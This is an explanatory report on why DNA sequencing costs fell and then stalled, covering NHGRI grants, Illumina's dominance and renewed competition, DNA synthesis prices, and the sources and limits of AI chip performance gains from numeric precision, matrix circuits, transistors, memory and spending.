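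Jeffery Schloss, who later ran NHGRI's sequencing grants, describes the solution, special review panels, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*. An advisory committee recommended them in 1988, and a permanent panel began reviewing proposals in 1990. Staff still had to persuade reviewers to judge this kind of work differently.

The sequencing centres developed some technology themselves, but centres that had to report their output several times a year had little reason to spend years on a method that might never work. NHGRI therefore funded outsiders too, including physicists, chemists and engineers. Of the 68 lead researchers who won grants under its early calls for new technology, 28 had never held an NIH research grant. Newcomers could easily build a tool that no biologist needed, so NHGRI staff advised them to find a biologist who wanted to use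 it.

### The $1,000 genome

NHGRI's 2004 programme aimed to cut the cost of a genome a hundredfold in five years, to $100,000, and another hundredfold in the next five, to $1,000. The first target required the cost to halve every nine months. At the average pace of Sanger sequencing between 2001 and 2007, the cost would have fallen only eightfold in five years. The chip roadmaps also set targets with dates, but these were close to the pace chipmakers were already keeping.

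Shendure and colleagues put the programme's total funding at $220 million, shared among more than 40 academic groups and 27 companies. That is about $22 million a year, roughly a fifth of what NHGRI was paying its sequencing centres. By 2013 the programme had funded 67 lead researchers, 35 of them new to NIH. The safest projects miniaturised and automated Sanger sequencing. One of the riskiest was an attempt to read DNA by pulling it through a nanopore, a hole a few billionths of a metre wide, and measuring how the passing bases change the flow of charged particles.

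David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea of nanopore sequencing in 1989. NHGRI first funded it in 1995 and went on supporting several groups for two decades. In 2015 the British company Oxford Nanopore put the first nanopore sequencer on sale. The company had received no money directly from NHGRI, but it had licensed technology from many researchers who had.

The grants helped other companies more directly. Pacific Biosciences (PacBio) grew out of research at Cornell University into watching an enzyme copy a single strand of DNA. It received an NIH small-business grant and then money from the 2004 programme, and began selling machines in 2011. Helicos, whose machines also read single molecules of DNA, grew out of a 1997 NHGRI grant to the physicist Stephen Quake. It began selling them in 2008, but their development had ended by 2017.

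A genome cost less than $100,000 by 2010, according to Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024), so laboratories met the first target roughly on time. If the cost had fallen by the same percentage each year from $10 million in 2004 to $1,000 in 2014, it would have been about $16,000 in late 2011. In NHGRI's series, it was already down to $7,743 by then, but it didn't drop below $1,000 until 2019, five years late.

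### How much credit the grants deserve

In a 2016 NHGRI post, the institute's director called this the most successful technology programme in NIH's history. Shendure and colleagues credit it with directly or indirectly supporting nearly every successful commercial sequencing machine. Neither source is neutral, since the first is NHGRI's own director and Schloss co-wrote the second. Two Stanford geneticists, Greenleaf and Sidow, also wrote in *The future of sequencing* (2014) that NHGRI's investments had seeded much of the progress.

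The $1,000 genome programme began too late to have produced the first of the new sequencers by itself. NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* dates the first awards to October 2004, and the American company 454 began selling the first next-generation sequencer in 2005. Even Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues (2020), in *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project*, describe the new methods as older ideas that nobody had fully developed.

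Some of those ideas came from Europe or from private companies. 454 relied on a technique that Mostafa Ronaghi and Pål Nyrén developed in Sweden in the 1990s, which produces a flash of light whenever a base joins the growing strand. By 2000 the company Lynx Therapeutics was reading large numbers of short DNA tags in parallel. Illumina's method came from Solexa, which two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, founded in 1998. Illumina bought Solexa in 2007 for about $650 million, three times the budget of NHGRI's whole programme. The price shows that investors had a strong reason to fund such work without grants, though it doesn't show how much Solexa had spent on research.

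Solexa's origins matter because Illumina's machines, which used Solexa's method, did the most to make sequencing cheaper. The methods that clearly owe the most to the grants, PacBio's and nanopore sequencing, reached the market when the steepest fall in cost was nearly over, and for years they cost more per genome than Illumina's. The grants probably sped up the fall between 2007 and 2011, but it is hard to argue that they caused most of it.

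NHGRI may have contributed more as a customer. It was spending over $100 million a year on centres that bought new machines early, reported problems to the makers and helped other laboratories use the machines. Governments had also paid for most of the reference genome, without which Solexa's very short reads would have been much less useful. This public spending was part of the reason private investors could expect a market for the machines they funded.

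### One dominant supplier

During the Human Genome Project, Applied Biosystems had a monopoly on sequencing machines. After 2005, at least six companies competed to sell next-generation machines. Shendure and colleagues report that the cost of reading a base fell about 10,000-fold between 2007 and 2012. Progress and competition then slowed at the same time, as companies stopped developing three of the rival machines. The Scientist reported that the cost of a genome in NHGRI's series rose 12% between April and October 2012, to $6,618.

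The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, investigated Illumina's market position when the company tried to buy PacBio for $1.2 billion. In its December 2019 *Complaint*, the FTC put Illumina's share of the American market for next-generation sequencing systems at over 80% since at least 2013 and over 90% since 2015. It alleged that Illumina had raised prices profitably without driving customers to other machines, and that it used its hundreds of patents to keep rivals out. The Chinese company BGI sold sequencers abroad but stayed out of the United States because Illumina claimed the machines infringed its patents.

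PacBio's machines were improving quickly by 2018. According to the FTC, Illumina considered responding with discounts and new products, but decided to try to buy PacBio. If so, Illumina could have made sequencing cheaper or better, but didn't because it hoped to buy its competitor instead. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated* records that the companies abandoned the deal in January 2020, so no judge ruled on these allegations.

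Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came to similar conclusions. Its *Summary of Provisional findings* (2019) puts Illumina's share of the world market at about 80%. It adds that Illumina could set a separate price for each customer, charging more to those with few alternatives.

Rob Carlson, the biophysicist who plotted early sequencing costs, had blamed weak competition years before. He argued that Illumina was in effect setting prices for the whole industry and had no reason to cut them much until a serious rival appeared (Carlson 2014). He also noted that the HiSeq X could at first sequence only human genomes, and that people inside Illumina had reportedly told the researcher Mick Watson that this limit was in the software. Such a restriction would have let Illumina offer large human projects a low price while charging everyone else more.

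Lack of competition can't fully explain the stall, though. Sanger sequencing kept getting cheaper while Applied Biosystems had its monopoly, partly because laboratories improved their own procedures. The sudden drop in cost in 2015 came from a new machine made by Illumina, whose share of the American market passed 90% that year.

A cut in public funding doesn't explain the slowdown either. Costs began to level off about three years before the old grant programme ended. In 2016 NHGRI awarded $6.75 million for new sequencing methods and $10.4 million for other genomic technology, compared with $14.5 million in the old programme's last round.

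### Production cost and selling price

The amount a laboratory spends on a genome depends partly on Illumina's prices for chemicals, which can be far higher than the cost of making them. Carlson relabeled his curves from "cost" to "price" in 2014 for this reason. The distinction hardly mattered when sequencing could get ten times cheaper in a year, but it became important once the curve flattened.

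Suppose Illumina spends $30 making the chemicals for one genome and sells them for $100. If it then cuts that cost to $15 but still charges $100, NHGRI's series doesn't change.

Illumina could hide only a limited amount of progress in this way. *Guggenheim maintains Illumina stock Buy rating following Roche's AXELIOS pricing* (2025) gives its company-wide gross margin as 68%, so $32 of every $100 in sales went on making the products. If that margin is roughly right for sequencing chemicals, selling them at cost would have cut their price by about two-thirds, or about 1.6 halvings.

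The cost of sequencing a genome halved nearly ten times in the four years before October 2011, but only about four times in the next ten and a half years. Removing Illumina's entire markup would have raised the later count to between five and six. Even that overstates the markup's effect, because Illumina presumably charged one in 2011 too, and a constant markup doesn't slow a decline.

So production costs must also have started falling more slowly. Weak competition may be one reason, since a company without strong rivals has less need to pay for the next improvement. Better chemistry also couldn't easily reduce some costs. In Illumina's $1,000 genome of 2014, the machine, labour and sample preparation accounted for $200, so even free chemicals would have made that genome only five times cheaper.

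### Competition returns

In September 2022 a human genome cost about $600 to sequence, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022). Several rivals to Illumina entered the American market that year. Some of Illumina's patents had expired, and a settlement with BGI allowed its affiliate MGI to sell machines there. Two American start-ups, Element and Ultima, also introduced machines. Ultima, which had raised about $600 million, promised to sequence a genome for $100. Its machine used a spinning silicon wafer instead of Illumina's glass flow cell, which it said spread the chemicals with less waste.

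Illumina announced a new machine the same year and said it would sequence a genome for $200, compared with $560 on its previous best model. Illumina must have been developing the machine for years, so the start-ups' announcements can't have prompted the work, but it knew when its patents would expire and could prepare for competition.

Companies have announced these prices per genome:

| Company | Earlier list price or claim | Latest list price or claim |
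|---|---|---|
| MGI | $100 (2020) | Under $100 |
| Ultima | $100 (2022), later $80 | $60 (October 2026) |
| Illumina | $200 (2022) | Perhaps $150 (2026) |
| Element | $200 (2022–23) | $100 (February 2026) |
| Roche | – | $150 (March 2026) |

MGI's figures come from its *Sequencing and the Human Genome Project*, and the $60 genome figure comes from an announcement by Ultima Genomics (2026). The $150 figure for Illumina is an estimate by sequencing blogger Keith Robison in *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026).

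These figures can't extend NHGRI's series because they mostly cover the chemicals and other supplies for a machine running at full capacity, while NHGRI also counted wages, overheads and the machine itself. How much the machine adds to the cost of each genome depends on how often it is used. A run on the sequencer that Roche (2026) launched in June costs $2,400 and reads 16 genomes, or $150 each. The machine costs $750,000. Spread over three years, as in NHGRI's accounts, that adds about $16 per genome for a laboratory that does four runs every weekday, but more than $300 for one that does a single run a week.

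Roche also seems to have room to cut its price. The $150 covers reading both strands of each piece of DNA, which helps catch errors. Nava Whiteford, another writer on sequencing, calculated that reading single strands would cost about $30 per genome, though the result might contain more errors. Robison thought Roche had priced cautiously and could compete harder later. One analyst quoted by MedTech Dive called the machine the "greatest credible competitive threat in years" to Illumina.

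The new prices show that sequencing had not reached a technical limit at $500 or $600. MGI's claim of a $100 genome in 2020 is especially relevant because patents were then keeping its machines out of the United States. NHGRI's centres were still spending $454 per genome in May 2021, though their figure includes more costs than MGI's.

But competition has not brought back the pace of 2007 to 2011. Ultima's announced price fell by 40% between May 2022 and October 2026, a rate that would halve it every six years. Illumina still has roughly 80% of the market, according to Front Line Genomics, so most laboratories have yet to switch to the cheaper machines. Further reductions may also be harder, and we can't tell from a few years of list prices whether this or the lack of switching explains the slower decline.

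### Writing DNA

Carlson began collecting figures in 2000, when so little had been published that he had to phone laboratories and ask how much time and effort they spent on sequencing. Others named the results "Carlson curves", which made him uncomfortable for years because they were only data, not a law of the universe. He also tracked DNA synthesis, making DNA with a chosen order of bases. Suppliers build short strands chemically, one base at a time, and join them to make genes.

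Carlson later published his figures, which give these prices per thousand bases:

| Year | Reading DNA | Making short strands | Making genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $50 | $150 | $4,000 |
| 2006 | $0.75 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 2009 | $0.008 | $80 | $390 |
| 2014 | $0.0016 | $60 | $150 |
| Halving time, 2003–2014 | 9 months | 8 years | 28 months |

The comparison stops in 2014 because his later sequencing figures imply a cost of about $5 per genome, which must be a mistake. Over those 11 years, reading DNA became about 31,000 times cheaper, while making short strands became only 2.5 times cheaper. Both technologies handle the same molecule and draw on much of the same science, so general progress in biology can't explain why reading became cheaper so much faster.

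One difference was that sequencing moved to machines that read millions of fragments at once, while makers of short DNA strands kept the same basic chemistry. In 2014 Carlson saw no replacement for that chemistry close to the market. Suppliers had also come to spend more on rent, insurance and wages than on materials, so cheaper chemicals would have made little difference.

The other difference was demand. A more powerful chip usually needs more transistors, so customers who want better computers buy more transistors. A company that uses synthetic DNA to make a product may need many versions while testing designs, but a single copy of the final one can produce billions of dollars' worth of goods. Orders for synthetic DNA grew, but the price per base fell about as fast, so as far as Carlson could tell, the industry's revenue had hardly grown in ten years. If the price halves and orders double,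 suppliers must make twice as much DNA without earning any more to spend on research.

Gene prices fell faster after 2014, from $150 per thousand bases to $20 in 2017, probably because suppliers began making more of their short DNA strands on arrays, surfaces that hold many different strands at once. Carlson had noted in 2014 that this was much cheaper than the usual method but generally gave lower quality. The price of short strands made the usual way fell only from $60 to $50.

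Prices can also fall without any improvement in the technology. Carlson found that many suppliers were selling synthetic DNA for less than it cost to make, and most of the companies that once offered it as a service no longer exist. "There is no technological determinism here," he wrote. He expected prices to rise now and then, when suppliers could no longer afford their losses or had fewer competitors.

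## What makes AI chips better each year?

The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest after laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. AI chips have also improved by doing one simple task many times in parallel. Smaller transistors have helped, but according to Nvidia, most of the gain since 2012 came from representing numbers with fewer bits and from building circuits for a single kind of calculation. Neither method can keep producing gains that large for much longer.

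### Multiplying matrices

An AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. To run the model, a computer turns the input into a list of numbers and multiplies it by one matrix after another. Each number in the result is a sum of products. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the matching weights are 5 and 4, that number is 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 = 22.

Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that such multiplications dominate AI computing. Most of them don't depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands at once. An AI accelerator is a chip designed for this work. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which grew out of chips for drawing graphics, and Google's TPUs. Google's first TPU ran AI models 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

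The chip also has to fetch every weight from memory, and this is often the slower job. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. For a single user, then:

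3.35 trillion weights per second × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations per second

Handling one request at a time uses 0.3% of the arithmetic circuits' capacity. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that the chip applies each weight to all their requests before fetching the next one. Keeping the circuits busy takes about 300 requests at once. But each conversation also has its own stored data, which the chip can't share between users, so long conversations keep the memory busy however many users the chip serves together.

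Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Comparing the two is close to an experiment on the effect of memory. The H200 reads data 43% faster and runs one common model up to 1.9 times as fast. The extra capacity probably explains the gain beyond 43%, because more users' data fits on the chip. Wing is an investment firm and 1.9 is a best case, but faster arithmetic can't explain the speedup, because both chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

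Large models also don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, and OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator has 216 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. At least three chips have to share the model and exchange intermediate results, so slow links between them leave them idle while they wait for data. Nvidia has quadrupled the speed of its links since the H100, from 900 gigabytes a second per chip to 3,600 in Rubin, its 2026 generation, according to NVIDIA (2026).

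### How fast the chips are improving

Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 180 AI accelerators.

| Quantity | Chips and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | AI chips since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Price-performance, average of chips sold | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
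| Price-performance across generations | Since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Operations per joule | Leading chips up to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth, per chip | Older data | 18% | 4.1 years |

The 60% and 32% figures come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. The growth rate for memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) comes from an older Epoch AI report copied on Longterm Wiki.

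For the newest price-performance estimate, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%. Price-performance grew unevenly over the three years measured, rising 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The data cover only one major change of chip generation, so it is too early to say that the long-run trend has sped up from 32% a year.

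The methods also differ. An earlier Epoch AI series included the cost of the surrounding server, while the new one covers only the accelerator. The new series also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score, so the 49% excludes much of the gain from using shorter numbers.

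Prices complicate the comparison, as they did for sequencing. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell chip. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large profit margin.

The energy-efficiency figures are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the rate in its title. The 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. Its example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 (2020), an increase of 32% a year.

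Memory used to improve much more slowly than arithmetic, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Nvidia has recently narrowed this gap. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, 2.4 times as many as the H100 two years earlier. Nvidia then announced 22 trillion for Rubin, though ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that the final specification is lower.

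Better memory and links can matter more to users than peak arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated how much work all the AI chips sold so far could do for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks and accumulate a lot of stored text. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity. The capacity is calculated, and in a test with a real model the GB300 reached about half of what the calculation predicted.

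### A thousandfold gain in ten years

In August 2023, Dally compared the K20X, an Nvidia GPU from 2012 that could do about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion. His second talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (November 2024), added the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The table gives his account of where the gains came from. These are Nvidia's own round numbers for peak performance, which no real program reaches.

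| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

**Newer chips use shorter numbers.** The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 reaches its peak speed with 8-bit numbers and the B200 with 4-bit ones. When you multiply by hand, you multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so numbers a quarter as long need a sixteenth of the steps. Circuits work in much the same way. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2.

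The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain differently, into factors of 4 from precision, 2.5 from manufacturing and 100 from architecture. For precision, it counts only the drop from 32 to 8 bits, and it credits the rest of the saving to architecture. In both breakdowns, smaller transistors account for only a factor of 2.5.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. If they are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, 1.5 must be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of a third. If each value is instead about 19% larger than the last, rounding a number that falls between two of them changes it by at most 9%. Engineers can also give each small group of weights its own scale, so that the 16 values cover only that group's range.

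**Matrix instructions.** A processor spends energy on reading each instruction and collecting the numbers for it. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5. Almost all the energy goes on preparation. Nvidia therefore added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers. One of these does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 of overhead:

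| Instruction | Energy per picojoule of arithmetic |
|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | (1.5 + 30) / 1.5 = 21 |
| One matrix block | (110 + 30) / 110 = 1.3 |

The change saves a factor of about 16. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only another factor of 1.3, so engineers can't get another gain that large by cutting overhead.

**Skipping zeros.** Some weights can be set to zero with little effect on a model's answers. The A100 and H100 can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, an arrangement called structured sparsity. Nvidia's peak figures include this doubling, but it applies only to models whose zeros fit that pattern. Without the doubling, the H100 is 500 times as fast as the K20X.

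**Smaller transistors.** Dally's factor of 3 over 12 years is less than 10% a year. It probably understates what shrinking did, because smaller transistors also help all those parallel multipliers fit on the chip. The Nvidia chip that Laws described in 2015 had over nine billion transistors. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so the count doubled about every two years. One of those doublings, though, came from using two pieces of silicon instead of one.

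AI chips improve partly by using more silicon and more power. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and the H100's successors had reached that limit, so Nvidia made the B200 by joining two pieces of the maximum size in one package. This doubles the performance of a "chip" but also roughly doubles the silicon cost, so it does little to improve performance per dollar.

Dally's chips became 5,000 times as fast but only 1,250 times as efficient, so they use about four times as much power. According to Epoch AI, the A100 draws 400 watts and the H100 draws 700. Current chips draw around 1,000. Since the end of Dennard scaling, adding circuits has added heat, and buyers of AI chips have been willing to pay for cooling that would be unreasonable in a desktop computer.

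### Which gains can be repeated

The improvement from the H100 to the B200 already seems to differ from that of the previous ten years. Dally's table attributes a factor of 2 to shorter numbers, 2 to more silicon and 1.2 to smaller transistors, but nothing to matrix instructions or skipping zeros, which together had contributed a factor of 25 in the earlier period.

Gains from shorter numbers will run out next. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. A 2-bit number has four possible values and a 1-bit number has two, so each step loses much more of the remaining detail than the last. Epoch AI concludes in its overview that most of the easy gains had gone by 2025. Each halving also doubled the number of weights a chip could read from memory per second, so that gain will run out too.

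Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how much growth remains without these gains. Raw operations per second grew by about 20% a year, and matrix circuits and shorter numbers added the rest. Growth of 20% a year gives a ninefold gain over 12 years, compared with Dally's 5,000-fold gain.

Rubin is the first test of this, since NVIDIA has kept the 4-bit format and still uses two pieces of silicon. Its announced peak for training is 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 3.5 times that of the first Blackwell chips and 2.3 times that of the GB300. Shorter numbers and a larger package can't explain the increase, so it presumably comes from TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, more power, and a larger share of the chip used for 4-bit circuits. That share also has a limit, because designers can remove only so many other circuits to make room.

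In practice, Rubin has gained less than its peak figures suggest. In NVIDIA's results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models, each Rubin GPU was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300, and at most 1.6 times as fast on six of the seven tests. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that better software alone sped up NVIDIA's existing hardware by 20 to 85%, depending on the model, so for some users programmers improved speed about as much as a new generation of chips did.

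Joining more pieces of silicon has also proved hard. In March 2026 Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra, a version with four pieces, due in 2027 (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). By June it had reportedly switched to a two-piece design because of concerns about manufacturing the four-piece one (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026).

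Designers can still make chips more specialised. Jalapeño is meant only for running finished models, not training them. It does 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 700 watts, and OpenAI says it beats Blackwell in performance per watt. But a chip can't become much more specialised without being tied to one model design, which might be out of date by the time the chip is ready.

In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt reports Dally's argument that each new processor now takes fresh invention, whereas a generation ago engineers could rely on the physics of shrinking transistors. That is true for chip designers, who once had only to wait for the next node, but the companies that made the lenses, insulators and light sources were already inventing then. Dally's breakdown of the gains still gives some reason to doubt that progress followed a fixed path. Performance has doubled about once a year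 since 2012, but the doublings came from unrelated sources, several of which happened to be available in the same decade.

### Better chips or more money?

The amount of computing that AI companies can use has grown much faster than any chip has improved, because they also buy more chips. A simple identity separates the two:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If a company spends three times as much and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, it gets 4.5 times as much. The factors below come from adding up the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's price-performance data, in constant dollars:

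| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Computing capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| Whole period | 16× | 2.5× | 40× |

Quarterly spending rose from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion. This increase accounted for four of the 5.3 doublings in computing capacity, or three-quarters. In 2023 it accounted for all of the growth, since a dollar bought slightly less computing capacity at the end of the year than at the beginning. By 2025, as Blackwell replaced the H100, better chips were contributing more to growth than extra spending.

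The largest training runs give a similar split over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The rest must come from price-performance:

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

This is close to the 49% a year measured directly from chip sales. In data on over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware costs doubled each year. Price-performance therefore improved only 25% a year, and spending again accounts for more than three-quarters of the doublings in performance.

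OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of about 1.3 each year, and more power stations and cables contributed the other factor of 3.

In late 2026, spending on computing was still growing faster than chips were improving, at least at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Much of this spending is rent paid to cloud companies, so it can't be used directly in the identity alongside the price of a chip.

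The identity also doesn't show cause and effect. Because sales fund research, spending this year can raise price-performance a few years later, but it can lower price-performance in the short run. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the memory's price jumped in early 2026 because suppliers couldn't keep up. The price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, just before the price jump.

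## Will AI hardware keep improving as fast?

Computing per dollar from AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, and it may have grown at the same pace since 2016. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, sold since 2025, with its P100 from 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but performs about 200 times as well, so each dollar buys 37 times as much computing, which is also growth of 49% a year over nine years.

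If progress follows a fixed path, this rate should hold through a boom or a slump. The other two explanations tie it to growth in production or in research budgets. Money, production and research are all still rising in late 2026, so we can't tell from the overall rate which explanation is right. Comparing the parts of an AI chip is more informative, because they are improving at very different rates.

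### Transistors

TSMC put its 2-nanometre node, N2, into mass production at the end of 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. The next full step, A14, follows in 2028, as Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026) reports. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* lists the gains that TSMC expects:

| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
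|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | +7–10% |
| N2U | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | +2–3% (logic) |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | +20% |
| A13 | A14 | – | – | +6% (logic) |

N2P and N2U are improved versions of N2. A16 is N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals.

In November 2026 TSMC put the density gain of its A14 chip process over N2P at 25%. If A14 comes two and a half years after N2, a gain of 20 to 25% means density would double every eight to ten years, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

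TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, blames this slow pace on growing complexity. He says it now takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14, build the factories and reach mass production (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度*, 2026). TSMC has plenty of money and more orders than it can fill, so a lack of funds doesn't explain the delay. The slow pace is evidence against the idea that chips improve at a constant rate, but also against the idea that enough spending can buy any rate.

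Weak competition may also contribute. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) reported that Intel's 14A node was due to enter production in early 2027, but Intel's factories were losing money at the time and outside customers were cautious. Samsung postponed its 1.4-nanometre node from 2027 to 2029. TSMC is probably under little pressure to hurry, and *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (IT之家, 2026) says most customers are expected to stay with N2P and N2U before moving to A14.

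Energy efficiency is improving somewhat faster than density. TSMC expects A12, a 2029 version of A14 with power wiring on the back, to be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, which it began producing in late 2024. That is about 18% a year, including gains from better chip design. The efficiency of AI chips as a whole has been improving by 30 to 40% a year.

Engineers are developing another transistor design, the CFET, which saves space by stacking the two types of transistor that most circuits need on top of each other instead of side by side. TSMC has already built a working memory cell this way and seems likely to adopt the design sometime after A12, according to 大原 (2026) in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露*.

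### The next lithography machines

ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, focus a wider cone of light, which raises n × sin θ from 0.33 to 0.55. This lowers the calculated limit on the narrowest printable line from about 10 nanometres to 6. If everything on a chip shrank by that much in both directions, nearly three times as many components would fit in the same area. Printing therefore isn't about to hit a hard limit, although other parts of a transistor may not shrink as easily.

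In July 2026 Intel became the first company to use High-NA EUV machines in volume production. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that Intel uses them to print some layers of its newest laptop processors, and that about as many chips work as with ordinary EUV. Samsung plans to use High-NA for memory chips by 2028 and TSMC for advanced chips from 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*.

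TSMC's Kevin Zhang says the company can still get enough out of its current EUV machines. DonanımHaber adds that TSMC is already spending heavily on new factories to meet AI demand, which makes this a bad time to buy the most expensive tools. If so, the boom has led TSMC to make more chips with existing technology and delay moving to the next, even though higher sales can pay for faster progress.

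High-NA machines print a smaller area at once, so ASML and its customers want to use masks 12 inches across instead of six. They hope to have a pilot line by 2031 and be ready for production by 2033, so the largest chips may not get the full benefit for years.

### Will transistors keep getting cheaper?

Wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027, according to IT之家. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but suppose that an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2P wafer and holds 25% more transistors:

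1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96

A transistor would then be only 4% cheaper after a full node, or no cheaper if density rose by 20%. Part of any price increase would be profit for TSMC, but that wouldn't change what the buyer pays.

This matters less for AI chips than for phones. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the processor silicon made up only 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, while packaging made up 15% and memory 63%.

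### Memory

A chip keeps the data it will need soonest in SRAM, a fast memory built from the chip's own transistors. SRAM has shrunk even more slowly than the rest of the chip. By Hardwareluxx's figures, SRAM density rose by 6% from TSMC's N5 node to N3E and by 11% from N3E to N2, and it should rise by another 28% with A14. SRAM is still shrinking, but the three steps together increase density by only about 50% in the eight years from 2020 to 2028. At that rate, density would take more than 13 years to double.

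If designers can't fit more SRAM on a chip, the chip has to fetch more data from outside. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of thin memory chips stacked beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

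Companies now have to buy far ahead, as Nvidia's agreements with suppliers show. Its commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that they had reached $390 billion by October 2026.

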